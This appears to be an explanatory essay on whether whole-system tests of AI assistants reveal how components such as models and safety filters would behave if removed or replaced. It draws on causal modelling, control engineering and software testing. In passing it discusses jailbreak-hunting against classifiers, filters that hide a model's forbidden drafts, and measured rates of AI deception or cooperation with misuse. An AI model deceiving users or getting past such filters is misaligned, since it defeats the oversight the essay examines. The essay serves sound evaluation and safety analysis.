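# Whether testing a whole AI system shows how its components would behave under intervention

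## Components, whole-system tests and interventions

An AI assistant that people use through a website or an app has several parts. A language model, which is a neural network that continues text, produces most of what users see. The other parts include standing instructions from the developer, tools such as web search, stored notes from earlier sessions, and filters that block some requests or answers. Developers and outside testers mostly test the whole system by sending it requests and scoring its responses. A test that sets the system's inputs and records only its outputs is called a whole-system behavioural test, or black-box test.

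Many of the questions people hope to settle with such tests concern a part of the system. A company may want to know how the model would behave without the filter, or whether the filter would still work in front of a newer model. The answers are component counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if someone removed, replaced or moved a named component, or gave it inputs it does not normally get. A component is any part that an experimenter can single out for such a change. The philosopher Ismael argues in *Causal Content and Global Laws* that many arrangements of parts can produce the same overall behaviour, so good results for the whole do not automatically support claims about the parts.

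### The parts of an assistant and the parts of a model

In a typical assistant, the software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, places the request after a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The model reads both and produces text. If that text includes a command to a tool, for example to run a program, the scaffold carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. A filter checks the request, the draft answer or both, and either lets the answer through or stops it.

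Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is filtered by classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. According to Anthropic, this happens in under 5% of sessions. The product customers know as Fable 5 therefore consists of at least two language models and a set of classifiers.

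Anthropic also supplies the same main model in a second assembly, Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations. It has kept this arrangement since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November 2026 pair similarly.

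The model itself has parts. It turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer, until the last layer scores every possible next fragment of text. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces on a given input. An attention head is a larger unit that carries information from one position in the text to another. A direction is a fixed combination of many neurons' activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat neurons, attention heads and directions as separable components with distinct mechanisms. It is less clear which of them is the best unit of analysis. A single neuron often helps represent several concepts, and Geiger and colleagues regard any proposed division of a network into parts as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

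The same reasoning applies to a filter in an assistant and an attention head in a model, since each receives values from elsewhere in a larger system, transforms them and passes the result on. Someone who has a model's files can read and set any number inside the network exactly, which, as Geiger and colleagues point out, nobody can do with weather, brains or economies. But a customer who uses the assistant through a website can't set the filter or the head.

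### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model gives a precise meaning to changing one part of a system. Each variable in the model has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. If a variable's value is set outside the model, its equation states that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as overriding that variable's equation while leaving the other equations unchanged.

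A standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, has three variables: air pressure, a barometer reading and a storm. Let P be 1 on days of low pressure and 0 otherwise. In a simplified version the other two equations are:

- B = P (the barometer reads "low" exactly when pressure is low)
- S = P (a storm comes exactly when pressure is low)

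Suppose that pressure is low on three days in ten. Anyone who observes B = 1 can predict a storm with certainty. Now suppose that someone pushes the needle to "low" by hand, without looking at the weather. The equation B = 1 replaces B = P, but S = P still holds, so the chance of a storm remains three in ten. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Pr(S = 1 | B = 1) is 1, but Pr(S = 1 | do(B = 1)) is 0.3. A record of readings and storms, however long, directly gives only the first number. Finding the second requires an assumption about what causes what. *Causal Inference* (2025), an introduction to the field, includes this need for further assumptions in its definition of the subject.

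Whole-system tests do better than passive records in one respect: the tester chooses the request, and choosing an input is itself an intervention. But the tester sets nothing between the input and the output. The encyclopedia's article on manipulability contains a pair of equation systems that make the limitation visible. Both contain the equation Y = aX + U, and they differ in the equation for Z:

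- System 1: Z = bX + cY + V
- System 2: Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V

U, V and W stand for causes outside the model. Substituting the equation for Y into System 1 yields System 2, so the two fit exactly the same data on X, Y and Z. Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, so that d = 7, and the outside causes are zero. If an experimenter sets X to 1, both systems give Y = 2 and Z = 7. If the experimenter then also sets Y to 0, Z drops to 1 in System 1 but stays at 7 in System 2. If X is the request, Y an internal component and Z the answer, no experiment that sets only the request can distinguish the two systems, even though the component affects the answer only in System 1.

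An intervention on a component must also affect the outcome only through that component. In a drug trial, patients may recover because being treated encourages them, even if the drug does nothing. Similarly, if an engineer switches off an AI system's filter by moving the model to a server with a different system prompt, the engineer has changed two components, and either could explain a change in the answers. The method assumes that someone can change one mechanism without changing the others, an assumption that can be false for a given system.

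### Four questions about a component

Component counterfactuals come in four forms, which correspond to different changes in the equations.

| What would happen if the component were… | Change to the equations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| removed? | A constant takes the place of the component's output | An assistant runs without its filter |
| replaced? | Another function takes the place of the component's own | A newer model goes behind the old filter |
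| moved to another system? | The component keeps its function, and the equations around it change | A company builds the model into its own product |
| given inputs it never normally gets? | The component keeps its function, and the experimenter sets its inputs directly | A tester sends a tool commands that the model never issues |

The answer to one of these questions may not hold for another. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 comes close to a removal experiment, because both use the same model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks at a computer's command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to the software vendor Vellum, which took the figures from Anthropic's table. Vellum attributes the gap to tasks in which the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The gap is a fair measure of how much those safeguards lowered the score on that test. The same safeguards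 might lower a weaker model's score by less, because that model might have failed the blocked tasks anyway.

In Anthropic's tests with the card game *Slay the Spire*, the benefit of memory depended on the model using it. Access to persistent notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, so the gain measured with one model would have poorly predicted the gain with the other. In Anthropic's other gaming example, earlier Claude models struggled with *Pokémon FireRed* even in harnesses that gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game in a minimal harness that supplied only screenshots. Because both the model and the harness changed, this comparison does not isolate what the tools contributed.

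Ablation is one of the two main techniques researchers use to study interventions on components inside a network. They remove a component's contribution, or replace it with a neutral value, and measure what changes. They commonly set activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, add random noise, or substitute values from another input. The results are not straightforward to interpret because later components may compensate for the loss.

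An activation swap sets a component to the value it takes on one input while the network processes another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this an "interchange intervention", and many papers call it activation patching.

### Three bodies of evidence

Evidence about a system can be its results on a finite test set, its complete input-output function, or facts about the mechanism that computes this function. Geiger and colleagues use a task small enough to distinguish these three kinds of evidence. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. Each of the four shapes has three possible values, so there are 81 possible inputs.

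A tester who tries 20 of the 81 inputs and gets 20 right answers still doesn't know how the system would handle the other 61. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, trying all 81 reveals its complete input-output function, and further black-box tests could add nothing. The tester still wouldn't know the mechanism. Two systems could give identical answers to all 81 inputs even if one compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results, while the other looks up the answer in a table of 81 rows.

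Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the pairwise method and checked it with activation swaps. Given two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, the network finds a match in the first pair and none in the second, and outputs False. They then replaced its internal value for the first pair with the value from an input that begins with a square and a triangle, which do not match. The output changed to True, as the pairwise method predicts, even though the input was the same. A lookup table has no such intermediate value to swap. Geiger and colleagues count 81 plain inputs in the full check, 6,561 swaps that draw on one other input and 531,441 that draw on two, so even for a toy network, testing the mechanism takes thousands of times as many tests as testing the behaviour. When the same network learns the task by training, they report, inspecting its weights gives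 no insight into whether it uses the pairwise method.

Testing can't establish even the complete input-output function of a deployed assistant. Fable 5 accepts inputs of up to a million tokens (text fragments), according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Before releasing the model, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat the safeguards across the board. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial round of testing. More testing of this kind narrows the gap between a finite test set and the complete function, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the complete function and the mechanism, which is the subject of the philosophical argument about components.

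### Who asks component questions

Auditors ask how components would behave under intervention because they often have to judge systems other than the one they can test. An outside team that tests an assistant with its classifiers switched on learns how well the whole system resists misuse. If the developer supplies the same model elsewhere with fewer safeguards, the team also needs to know how the model behaves on its own.

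Developers face the problem whenever they change a part. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic planned to narrow its classifiers over time and to give some biologists a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Each such change creates a system that earlier tests did not cover. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had a low rate of misbehavior, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, and inferred that Fable 5's level of alignment would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for sessions in which no classifier intervenes, since the classifiers are separate systems and the same model produces the answers. In the remaining sessions, Opus 4.8 produces the answers, and a test of Mythos 5 is no direct evidence about those answers.

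Companies that build a model into their own products have the least access and often ask the most specific questions. They supply their own system prompt, tools and memory, so the developer's published scores describe the model in a different scaffold. Several of Anthropic's customers tested Fable 5 themselves before its release. The payments company Stripe, for example, tried it on a codebase of 50 million lines. This trial is good evidence about the model in Stripe's setting until Stripe changes its tools or Anthropic changes the model.

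## Why the behaviour of a whole need not fix what its parts would do

A dispute about causes in physics led to the claim that a full account of a system's behaviour can leave out what its parts would do. Russell (1912) held that physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none, and dismissed the law of causality as "a relic of a bygone age". His model of a mature science was Newton's theory of gravitation. Its equations relate the positions and velocities of all bodies in a system at one time to those at any other, earlier or later. An ordinary causal claim, such as "striking the match lit it", has a direction and concerns two small events. Russell concluded that exact science has no place for such claims.

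Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agreed that we can't derive causal laws from laws of association, which state how often things occur together, but argued that we still need causal laws. People with life insurance from TIAA, an insurer of college teachers, live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers. Buying a TIAA policy doesn't lengthen anyone's life, as the company admitted in a letter to Cartwright. Anyone choosing a strategy needs to know which associations they can exploit, and they can't learn this from the frequencies alone.

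A cause can even make its effect less likely overall. In an example that Cartwright takes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, an experimenter picks a sample of either uranium or polonium at random and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. The chance of many clicks is 0.1 with the uranium and 0.9 with the polonium, so it is 0.5 overall. Drawing the uranium therefore lowers the chance of many clicks, but if many clicks follow, the uranium caused them. To avoid being misled by such cases, Cartwright compares only situations that are alike in all other causes of the effect. This requires knowing the other causes, and Cartwright accepts that two worlds could share every law of association and still differ in their causal laws.

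Pearl later supplied the equations and interventions that make such differences precise. Ismael uses them to extend the point from frequencies to strict laws, which have no exceptions and involve no chance.

### Three hypotheses that fit one law

Ismael argues against "globalism", the assumption that the most basic laws give the state of the whole universe at one time from its state at another. Suppose a system has a law of this kind, which guarantees that a quantity A always equals k times a quantity B, and that a later quantity C depends on the two. This information is compatible with at least three causal hypotheses: A causes C, B causes C, or an earlier quantity D causes all three.

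Some numbers make the problem easier to see. Let k be 2, and suppose that C is 6 whenever B is 1 and A is 2, and rises in proportion. The hypotheses then correspond to these equations:

- A causes C: C = 3A
- B causes C: C = 6B
- D causes all three: A = 2D, B = D and C = 6D

If B is 2, every hypothesis predicts that A is 4 and C is 12, and their predictions also match for any other value of B. Their predictions differ only when someone changes one quantity and holds others fixed. The table gives the value of C after each of three such interventions, starting from D = 1, B = 1, A = 2 and C = 6.

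| Intervention | If A causes C | If B causes C | If D causes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 4 and keep B at 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Set B to 2 and keep A at 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Set D to 2 and keep A at 2 and B at 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Setting A or B alone violates the rule that A is always twice B. Setting D while holding A and B fixed breaks whatever link D has to them. Ismael calls suppositions of this kind counterlegals, because they run counter to the law. A and B never vary independently in any history the law allows, so even a complete record of the system's behaviour over all time would not show which hypothesis is true.

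The list of hypotheses could be much longer. Any equation of the form C = pA + qB fits the law as long as 2p + q = 6, so A and B could contribute to C in infinitely many proportions. In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, an earlier version of the argument, Ismael makes the general claim that almost any set of equations for a whole system with two or more variables fits several conflicting accounts of its causal structure. The accounts disagree only about cases the equations don't cover.

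### The washing machine

Ismael illustrates the argument with a washing machine. In principle, a single equation could give the machine's final state from its initial state, which would be enough for someone who only wanted to predict the machine's behaviour. Someone repairing the machine needs a diagram that divides it into parts, such as the drum and the agitator, and shows how each part would behave if it were taken out and its input varied freely. The equation for the whole machine doesn't contain that information, because different arrangements of different parts could satisfy the same equation.

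Philosophers call a claim "modal" if it concerns what could, must or would happen, rather than what does. Ismael calls the rules for components "modally richer" than the rule for the whole. Suppose a washing machine's controller supplies its pump with only two voltages. The pump's rule covers every voltage, but the machine's equation depends only on what the pump does at those two. If the manufacturer fitted a different pump that behaved identically at both voltages but burned out at a higher one, the machine's equation would stay the same. Control engineers face a related difficulty when a part works inside a feedback loop, which ties the part's input to its output.

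Inferring the behaviour of the whole from its parts works much better. Anyone who knows the rules for the parts and how the parts fit together can work out the rule for the whole. Ismael credits this with much of the success of engineering, where a bridge of a new design usually stands up because its designers combined components they already understood. The inference depends on the parts following the same rules in the new arrangement as in the old one.

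### A model and a filter

Suppose two AI systems, X and Y, each have a model and a filter. A tester sends both the same 100 prompts, 20 of which ask for forbidden text. In X, the model drafts the forbidden text for all 20, and the filter replaces each draft with a refusal. In Y, the model writes the same 20 refusals itself, and the filter lets them through. Both systems give the same ordinary answers to the other 80 prompts, so their outputs match on every prompt and both get a perfect score.

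If the developers remove the filters and rerun the test, X produces 20 violations and Y produces none. If they instead install a cheaper filter that catches 15 of the 20 forbidden drafts, X produces five violations and Y still produces none. In real systems, testers have measured this kind of masking, in which one component keeps another's behaviour out of the output.

X and Y are the two extremes among many possibilities. For each of the 20 prompts, the model might either draft forbidden text or refuse, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of drafts behind the same outputs. Repeating the test a thousand times would not narrow them down, because the system's output depends on both the prompt and the filter's setting, and the filter is on in every run. Some combinations of prompt and setting therefore never occur in the evidence. Ismael's example has the same kind of gap, though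 there it arises because two quantities always change together.

If the filter can only pass a draft unchanged or replace it with a refusal, the 80 ordinary answers must be the model's own drafts, so removing the filter would cause at most 20 violations on these prompts. That limit could be enough for a developer who can tolerate 20 violations, but the test does not show where between zero and 20 the true number lies.

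The example also assumes that the filter's refusals look exactly like the model's. A tester of Claude Fable 5, by contrast, can learn from its notices to users which component stopped a request, but not what the main model would have written.

"Remove the filter" also does not fully specify an intervention. Ismael makes the general point with the example of a car engine, where how the output varies with the input depends on what the modeller holds fixed, including the arrangement of the parts and conditions such as temperature. Suppose the software around the model in X treats a missing filter as a fault and returns an error message to every request. Removing the filter would then produce no violations. The figure of 20 assumes that the software passes each draft straight to the user and that nothing else changes.

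### From laws of nature to test suites

In physics, the interventions in Ismael's argument are ones that a law of nature excludes, but removing a filter violates no law. The developer of X may need only to change a line in a configuration file, and the test results don't cover the removal only because nobody ran the test that way. Ismael notes that experimenters can intervene on a variable by letting a random process set its value. The developer of X could do this in a closed test environment by switching off the filter for a random 50 of the 100 prompts. About ten violations should appear, while the same experiment on Y would produce none.

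The AI tester knows less about the whole system than the observer in the physics example, who knows the law for the whole system and therefore everything it would do without interference. The tester knows only how the system behaved on a finite set of tests.

It would still be a problem if questions about components had no definite answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides, where an intervention may be physically impossible. Perhaps every process that could change the moon's pull would also disturb the tides in some other way, for instance by moving another massive body. The philosopher James Woodward, a leading defender of the view that causal claims are claims about interventions, argues that the claim about the moon is still legitimate. Newton's theory gives a principled answer to what the tides would do if only the moon's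 pull changed, and Woodward thinks this matters more than whether anything could bring about that change.

A neural network is a more favourable case than the tides. Its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and the program that runs it specify every step of its calculation. To find out what would happen if a particular neuron had the value zero on a given prompt, an engineer runs the network up to that neuron, sets its value to zero and runs the remaining layers. Models often choose among possible next words partly at random, so the engineer must also fix the random choices or report a probability. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then calculate the answer.

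Testing a whole AI system can leave open how its components would behave under intervention, but there is still a fact about this, which someone with enough access can discover. For example, X's developer can find out how X would behave without its filter by removing the filter and running 100 prompts, which a customer on the website can't do.

Even with access to the weights, each calculation shows the effect of only one intervention on one input. The weights also don't determine how a user would reply to an unfiltered answer or what a website would return to a tool. Finally, the intervention must be specified precisely. The question "What would the model do if it had no tendency to deceive?" doesn't specify which numbers to change, and different ways of making it precise could give different answers.

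Some questions about interventions have no answer, even for someone with complete access to a system, including its weights. The essay *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* examines a theory by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, which requires the variables in a causal model to be distinct enough to take every combination of values. Playing poker and playing cards fail this condition, since nobody can do the first without the second. A direction in a network and the neurons that make it up also fail it, because an experimenter can't change the direction's value while every one of those neurons keeps its own. A filter and a model meet it, because they are separate programs and a developer can change either one alone.

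### Whether causal facts go beyond the laws

One could resist Ismael's conclusion by denying any facts about what would happen beyond those that follow from the laws for the whole. On this view, if the laws never let A and B vary separately, there is no fact about what C would do if they did, and the three hypotheses don't compete.

Ismael replies, following Cartwright, that people need causal facts in order to act. Someone who only wants to predict whether an engine will fail can treat dirty oil as a warning sign. A mechanic has to know whether the dirty oil causes the failure or is merely a symptom, because cleaning it will help only if it is the cause. Ismael also argues that it would be odd to trust claims about whole possible universes more than claims about parts that we can test. Scientists can isolate a part of the world in a laboratory, vary its inputs and observe the results, but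 nobody can observe a universe other than the actual one.

The reply from practical need shows only that people have to reason as if there were causal facts. An opponent could accept this and still deny that the facts exist. The point about experiments is harder to avoid. In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Dewar and Weatherall (2026) develop a related argument at length against Humeanism, the view that laws of nature are only summaries of what actually happens. They object that Humeanism can't explain why anyone should expect experiments on new arrangements to produce knowledge of laws.

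One of Dewar and Weatherall's examples is Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery in 1820 that an electric current affects a compass needle. By Ørsted's account, others had looked for the effect with the needle at right angles to the wire and had seen nothing. Ørsted placed the needle parallel to the wire, and it turned to a right angle when the current flowed. The earlier experimenters had seen no movement because their needles were already in the position to which the current would have turned them. Dewar and Weatherall argue that if laws merely summarised past and future events, nobody would have reason to expect a law found in familiar arrangements to hold in a new one. Humeans can answer that the laws also summarise experiments and their results. Dewar and Weatherall think this misses the point, because experimenters need a reason to expect a result before it occurs.

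The dispute remains open, but it matters little for X and Y, because these systems differ in what actually happens. When the tester sends the 20 prompts, X's model writes 20 forbidden drafts, which exist in the computer's memory until the filter replaces them, and Y's model writes none. The outputs are only a small part of what happened and don't show this difference, but even a philosopher who believes only in actual events can accept it.

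### Recombining the parts

Ismael raises the more technical objection that the washing machine seems to hold extra information about its parts only because we can imagine taking it apart. Suppose a theory allows every arrangement of parts as a possible universe. Then, for every intervention on a part, some possible universe has the part in exactly that situation, and the theory gives a law for that universe too. Someone who knew the laws for all the possible universes could work out the rules for the parts.

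Ismael accepts the reasoning but replies that it relies on a different kind of law. A law describing how our universe changes over time covers one arrangement of parts, while a theory specifying which universes are possible covers all arrangements, and physicists build such a theory from rules for simple components. On this account, we know which arrangements are possible because we understand the parts, so the objection confirms that knowledge of the parts comes first. Ismael concedes that the principle of free recombination is not a truth of logic and that its status is contested. A universe might have constraints on its overall arrangement that don't follow from the rules for its parts.

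For AI systems, the objection is a useful reason to test more than one assembly. The results of testing many assemblies might fix what their components would do, even though the results of testing one don't. For example, two models that can each run behind either of two filters, or without one, make six assemblies. Testing all six on the same prompts shows directly how each model behaves without a filter, and how much each filter changes each model's output. Anthropic supplies one model as both Fable and Mythos, which provides a small part of such a comparison.

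The number of assemblies grows quickly, however. A system with five components, each available in three versions, has 3⁵, or 243, assemblies. To avoid testing them all, a developer has to assume that some components don't affect one another. The approach also works only for parts that developers can separate. Customers can't get a version of a model with one attention head removed, so without the weights they can't recombine parts inside the network in the same way.

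### The open systems argument

Ismael's chapter resembles another argument about causes and whole systems, which has attracted detailed criticism. Reutlinger, in *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, calls it the "open systems argument" and finds its fullest version in Woodward's work. The argument starts from the view that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention has to come from outside the system, and the universe has no outside. The argument concludes that causal claims can be true or false only of open systems, such as cells and economies, and not of the universe that fundamental physics describes. If the argument worked, it would explain how Russell could be right to reject causes in fundamental physics while biologists and economists are right to look for them.

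The inspiration was a remark of Pearl's that, if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Reutlinger has four objections to the argument that Woodward and others built on it:

- It assumes what it should explain. An open system is one that outside causes can influence, so the definition of openness already uses the idea of a cause. The argument also takes for granted that interventions affect the future and not the past.
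- Interventions on a closed universe are possible in the sense that Woodward requires, which is only that they involve no contradiction. We can imagine an extra particle arriving in a Newtonian universe and changing the speed of another, and then use Newton's laws to work out what follows.
- Possible interventions don't by themselves give causation its direction in time. Newton's laws also run backwards, so without an assumption about direction, a change in a later state implies a change in an earlier one.
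- Pearl's remark concerns how investigators find out about causes, and it does not follow that causal claims about a closed system have no meaning.

Woodward's argument is meant to show that causal claims don't apply to the universe as a whole. Ismael's instead shows that laws for a whole can leave open the causal facts about its parts, and it applies to a washing machine as well as to a universe. Ney (2016), in *Commentary for an Author-Meets-Critics Session on Causal Reasoning in Physics*, separates two worries that help to distinguish the arguments. One is that an intervention may have to break a dependence that the laws of physics guarantee, and the other is that the universe has no outside from which to intervene. Ismael's counterlegals relate to the first worry, and Reutlinger's criticism is directed at the second.

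Most of the criticism therefore doesn't affect Ismael's argument. The objection about time doesn't apply, because Ismael explicitly sets aside the direction of causation as a separate issue. The example of the extra particle doesn't help either, because once the particle has arrived, the universe is in a state that Newton's laws cover, and we can calculate what happens next. By contrast, if someone sets A to 4 while B stays at 1, the system is in a state that its law excludes, so the law gives no next step. We would need the rules for the parts to calculate one.

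The charge of circularity applies to Ismael, who relies on experimenters' ability to isolate a system, which means shielding it from outside causes. The circularity would be a serious problem for anyone trying to define causation without causal terms, but Ismael is not trying to do that and accepts that any definition of an intervention must use them.

Reutlinger's distinction between method and meaning also applies, since Ismael doesn't separate the source of our beliefs about what would happen from the nature of the facts themselves. A critic could accept that we learn about components by experimenting on them and still want a separate account of what makes the resulting claims true. Someone deciding whether to remove a filter can do without that account, but they need to know how many violations would follow, and the test results for X and Y don't settle that.

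## When system-level data do determine a component

Engineers often have to work out what a part does from data on the whole system, because they can't run the part alone. Some machines are unstable without their controllers, and stopping a factory for an experiment may cost too much. Control engineers have proved conditions under which system data determine how a part behaves. Software engineers have similarly studied when tests of a program also count as tests of the code inside it.

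### A component inside a feedback loop

Suppose a component turns an input u into an output y by the rule y = 3u + v, where v is an unmeasured disturbance. The component's gain is 3, so raising the input by 1 raises the output by 3. A controller reads the output and sets the input to u = −2y, which pushes the output back towards zero. An engineer has a long record of u and y and wants to find the gain.

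Substituting the controller's rule into the component's gives y = −6y + v, so y = v/7. When v is 7, y is 1 and u is −2. When v is 14, y is 2 and u is −4. Every pair in the record satisfies y = −0.5u, so fitting a line to the data gives a slope of −0.5. That line is the controller's rule rearranged, so its slope describes the controller and would still be −0.5 if the component's true gain were 10 or zero.

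A longer record doesn't help, because the input and the disturbance never vary separately, just as A and B never do in Ismael's example of a law that ties them together. Engee's *Closed-loop identification*, a documentation page for engineering software, simulates a similar loop and gets estimates from 8,000 samples that are as bad as those from 80.

The engineer can separate them by adding a signal r, chosen without regard to v, so that u = r − 2y. Solving the two equations again gives:

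- y = (3r + v)/7
- u = (r − 2v)/7

Raising r by 7 now raises y by 3 and u by 1, and the ratio of the two responses is the gain, 3. The disturbance still affects every measurement, but it is unrelated to r, so its effects average out over a long record. In *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture course at Linköping University, Enqvist calls this the classic way to apply spectral analysis to a system with feedback.

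Even with the added signal, the original method of fitting a line to u and y gives a biased estimate. The slope is 0.2 if r and v have equal variance, and about 2.87, close to the true value, if the variance of r is 100 times that of v. The signal also has to be strong enough. In Engee's simulation, all three methods tried gave poor estimates when the signal was weak and the feedback was strong.

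An engineer who knows the controller's rule can instead calculate the component's gain from the response of y to r. A component with gain g would give a response of g/(1 + 2g). The measured response is 3/7, so g is 3. But if the engineer wrongly believes that the controller sets u to r − 1.5y, the same calculation gives a gain of 1.2. Knowledge about the rest of the system can replace a measurement, but an error in that knowledge leads to a wrong conclusion about the component.

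Changing the controller during the experiment can also make it possible to determine a component. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, considers a component whose next output is p times its present output plus q times its present input, plus noise. If the controller sets the input to −f times the output, the data determine only p − qf, which infinitely many pairs of p and q can produce. Suppose this value is 0.1 when f is 1, and −0.3 after the engineer changes f to 2. Only p = 0.5 and q = 0.4 fit both results. This is a simple version of testing one model behind several filters, and it relies on the component staying the same when the controller changes.

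A language model that uses tools also works in a loop, since the results it reads depend on the commands it issued. A model that writes careful commands may rarely see an error message in ordinary sessions, so the logs contain little about how it handles errors. A developer can find out by returning error messages at random, which serves the same purpose as r.

### One module in a network

Many systems have more than one loop, and control engineers represent them as networks. Each node carries a signal, and each link, called a module, turns the signal at one node into a contribution to the signal at another. A module is identifiable if the available data and assumptions leave only one possibility for it.

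*Single module identifiability in linear dynamic networks with partial excitation and measurement* (Shi, Cheng and Van den Hof, 2021) gives an example with three nodes, in which node 1 affects node 3 both directly and through node 2. The earlier equations for X, Y and Z have the same arrangement, with a direct effect of 1 and indirect steps of 2 and 3. An engineer who injects a signal only at node 1 and measures nodes 1 and 3 finds the total effect of 7 but can't divide it between the two routes. If the engineer also injects a signal at node 2 and measures that node, they can find the steps of 2 and 3 and subtract their product from 7 to get the direct effect of 1.

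For larger networks, Gevers, Bazanella and da Silva (2018), in *A practical method for the consistent identification of a module in a dynamical network*, prove that either of two experiments is enough to identify the module from node i to node j:

- **Working from the input:** inject independent signals at node i and at every node it feeds directly, and measure all the nodes it feeds. The engineer needs to know which nodes those are.
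- **Working from the output:** inject independent signals at every node that feeds node j directly, and measure those nodes and node j. The engineer needs to know which nodes feed node j.

Neither experiment requires a map of the rest of the network. Gevers and colleagues tested the first on a simulated network of 20 nodes, where they estimated the two numbers that describe the module from node 4 to node 3. Node 4 feeds nodes 3, 5 and 6, so they injected signals at all four nodes and measured the last three. Their estimates were −0.2992 and 0.7979, and the true values were −0.3 and 0.8.

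They also tried an older method, which fits the signal at node 3 to the signals at the four nodes that feed it. Injecting a signal only at node 4, the module's own input, gave poor estimates, averaging about 0.05 and 70.9 over a thousand simulated runs, although it seems the natural experiment. Injecting a signal only at node 5 gave nearly the right answer, as did injecting signals at nodes 1 and 7, neither of which feeds node 3 directly. The method works only if the four signals vary separately, and predicting which injections will achieve this may require knowledge of the whole network.

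Shi and colleagues study networks where engineers can access only some of the nodes. One of their results covers a module whose input and output are both measured. To determine that module, the engineer has to find a set of blocking nodes that intercepts the other routes by which the injected signals could reach the module's output. Independent signals must reach the module's input and each blocking node along paths that share no nodes. The engineer must also measure the blocking nodes, either directly or through separate paths to measured nodes. Unmeasured noise can sometimes replace an injected signal. Shi and colleagues also show that engineers have to choose the injection and measurement points together, because each choice affects the requirements for the other.

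These theorems assume that the modules are linear, so that doubling a module's input doubles its response, and that the noise keeps the same statistical properties throughout. They also assume that the engineer knows the relevant connections between modules.

### Tests of a program and tests of its parts

Software testers can't usually summarise a component by its gain, so they ask whether they have tried enough different inputs. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, calls a rule for deciding this an adequacy criterion. Branch coverage, for example, requires the tests to take every branch in the code at least once. Weyuker proposed eight axioms that any acceptable criterion should satisfy, including these two about parts and wholes:

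- **Antidecomposition:** for some program P with a component Q, a test set T is adequate for P, but T′ is inadequate for Q. T′ contains all the values that the variables take on entry to Q when P runs on T.
- **Anticomposition:** for some programs P and Q, T is adequate for P, and the set of outputs P(T) is adequate for Q, yet T is inadequate for P;Q, the program that runs P and then Q.

A short piece of Python code illustrates antidecomposition:

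```python
def largest(xs):            # component Q
    return xs[-1]           # returns the last item

def top_score(scores):      # program P
    return largest(sorted(scores))
```

Suppose the criterion requires at least one list that is not in ascending order. The single test [3, 9, 4] is then adequate for `top_score`. But `top_score` sorts the list first, so `largest` receives [3, 4, 9] and is not adequately tested by the same criterion. `largest` is in fact wrong, because it returns 4 when given [3, 9, 4] directly. Even testing `top_score` on every possible list of scores would not expose this mistake. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine that only receives sorted data. In the extreme case, the program never runs the component.

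The following code illustrates anticomposition:

```python
def clean(hours, pay):      # program P
    if hours > 99:
        hours = 0           # treat as a typing error
    return hours, pay

def hourly(hours, pay):     # program Q
    if pay > 0:
        return pay / hours
    return 0
```

Here the criterion is path coverage, which requires the tests to follow every route through the code. Each function has two routes. The inputs (120, 0) and (8, 80) cover both routes through `clean`, and its outputs, (0, 0) and (8, 80), cover both routes through `hourly`. The combined program has four routes, and these tests follow only two. On the input (120, 80), `clean` changes the hours to 0 and `hourly` then divides by zero.

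Branch coverage satisfies neither axiom. Tests that take every branch in a program also take every branch in its components, so tests that are adequate for the program by this criterion are also adequate for its components. But this is a weak guarantee, because `largest` has no branches and a single sorted list is enough to cover it.

Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Test Coverage and Adequacy*, report that the computer scientist Richard Hamlet, and separately Zweben and Gourlay, questioned whether axioms could usefully compare criteria, since Weyuker's didn't distinguish most of them. The critique by Zweben and Gourlay (1989), *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, appeared with a reply from Weyuker. Weyuker had already tried to strengthen the set in a sequel, *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria*, which, according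 to Zhu and colleagues, added three axioms. One requires tests to run every statement that can be run, and under another, renaming a program's variables should make no difference to which tests are adequate. The objection is about how well the axioms rank criteria, so it doesn't affect the point about components, which needs only one example, such as `largest`.

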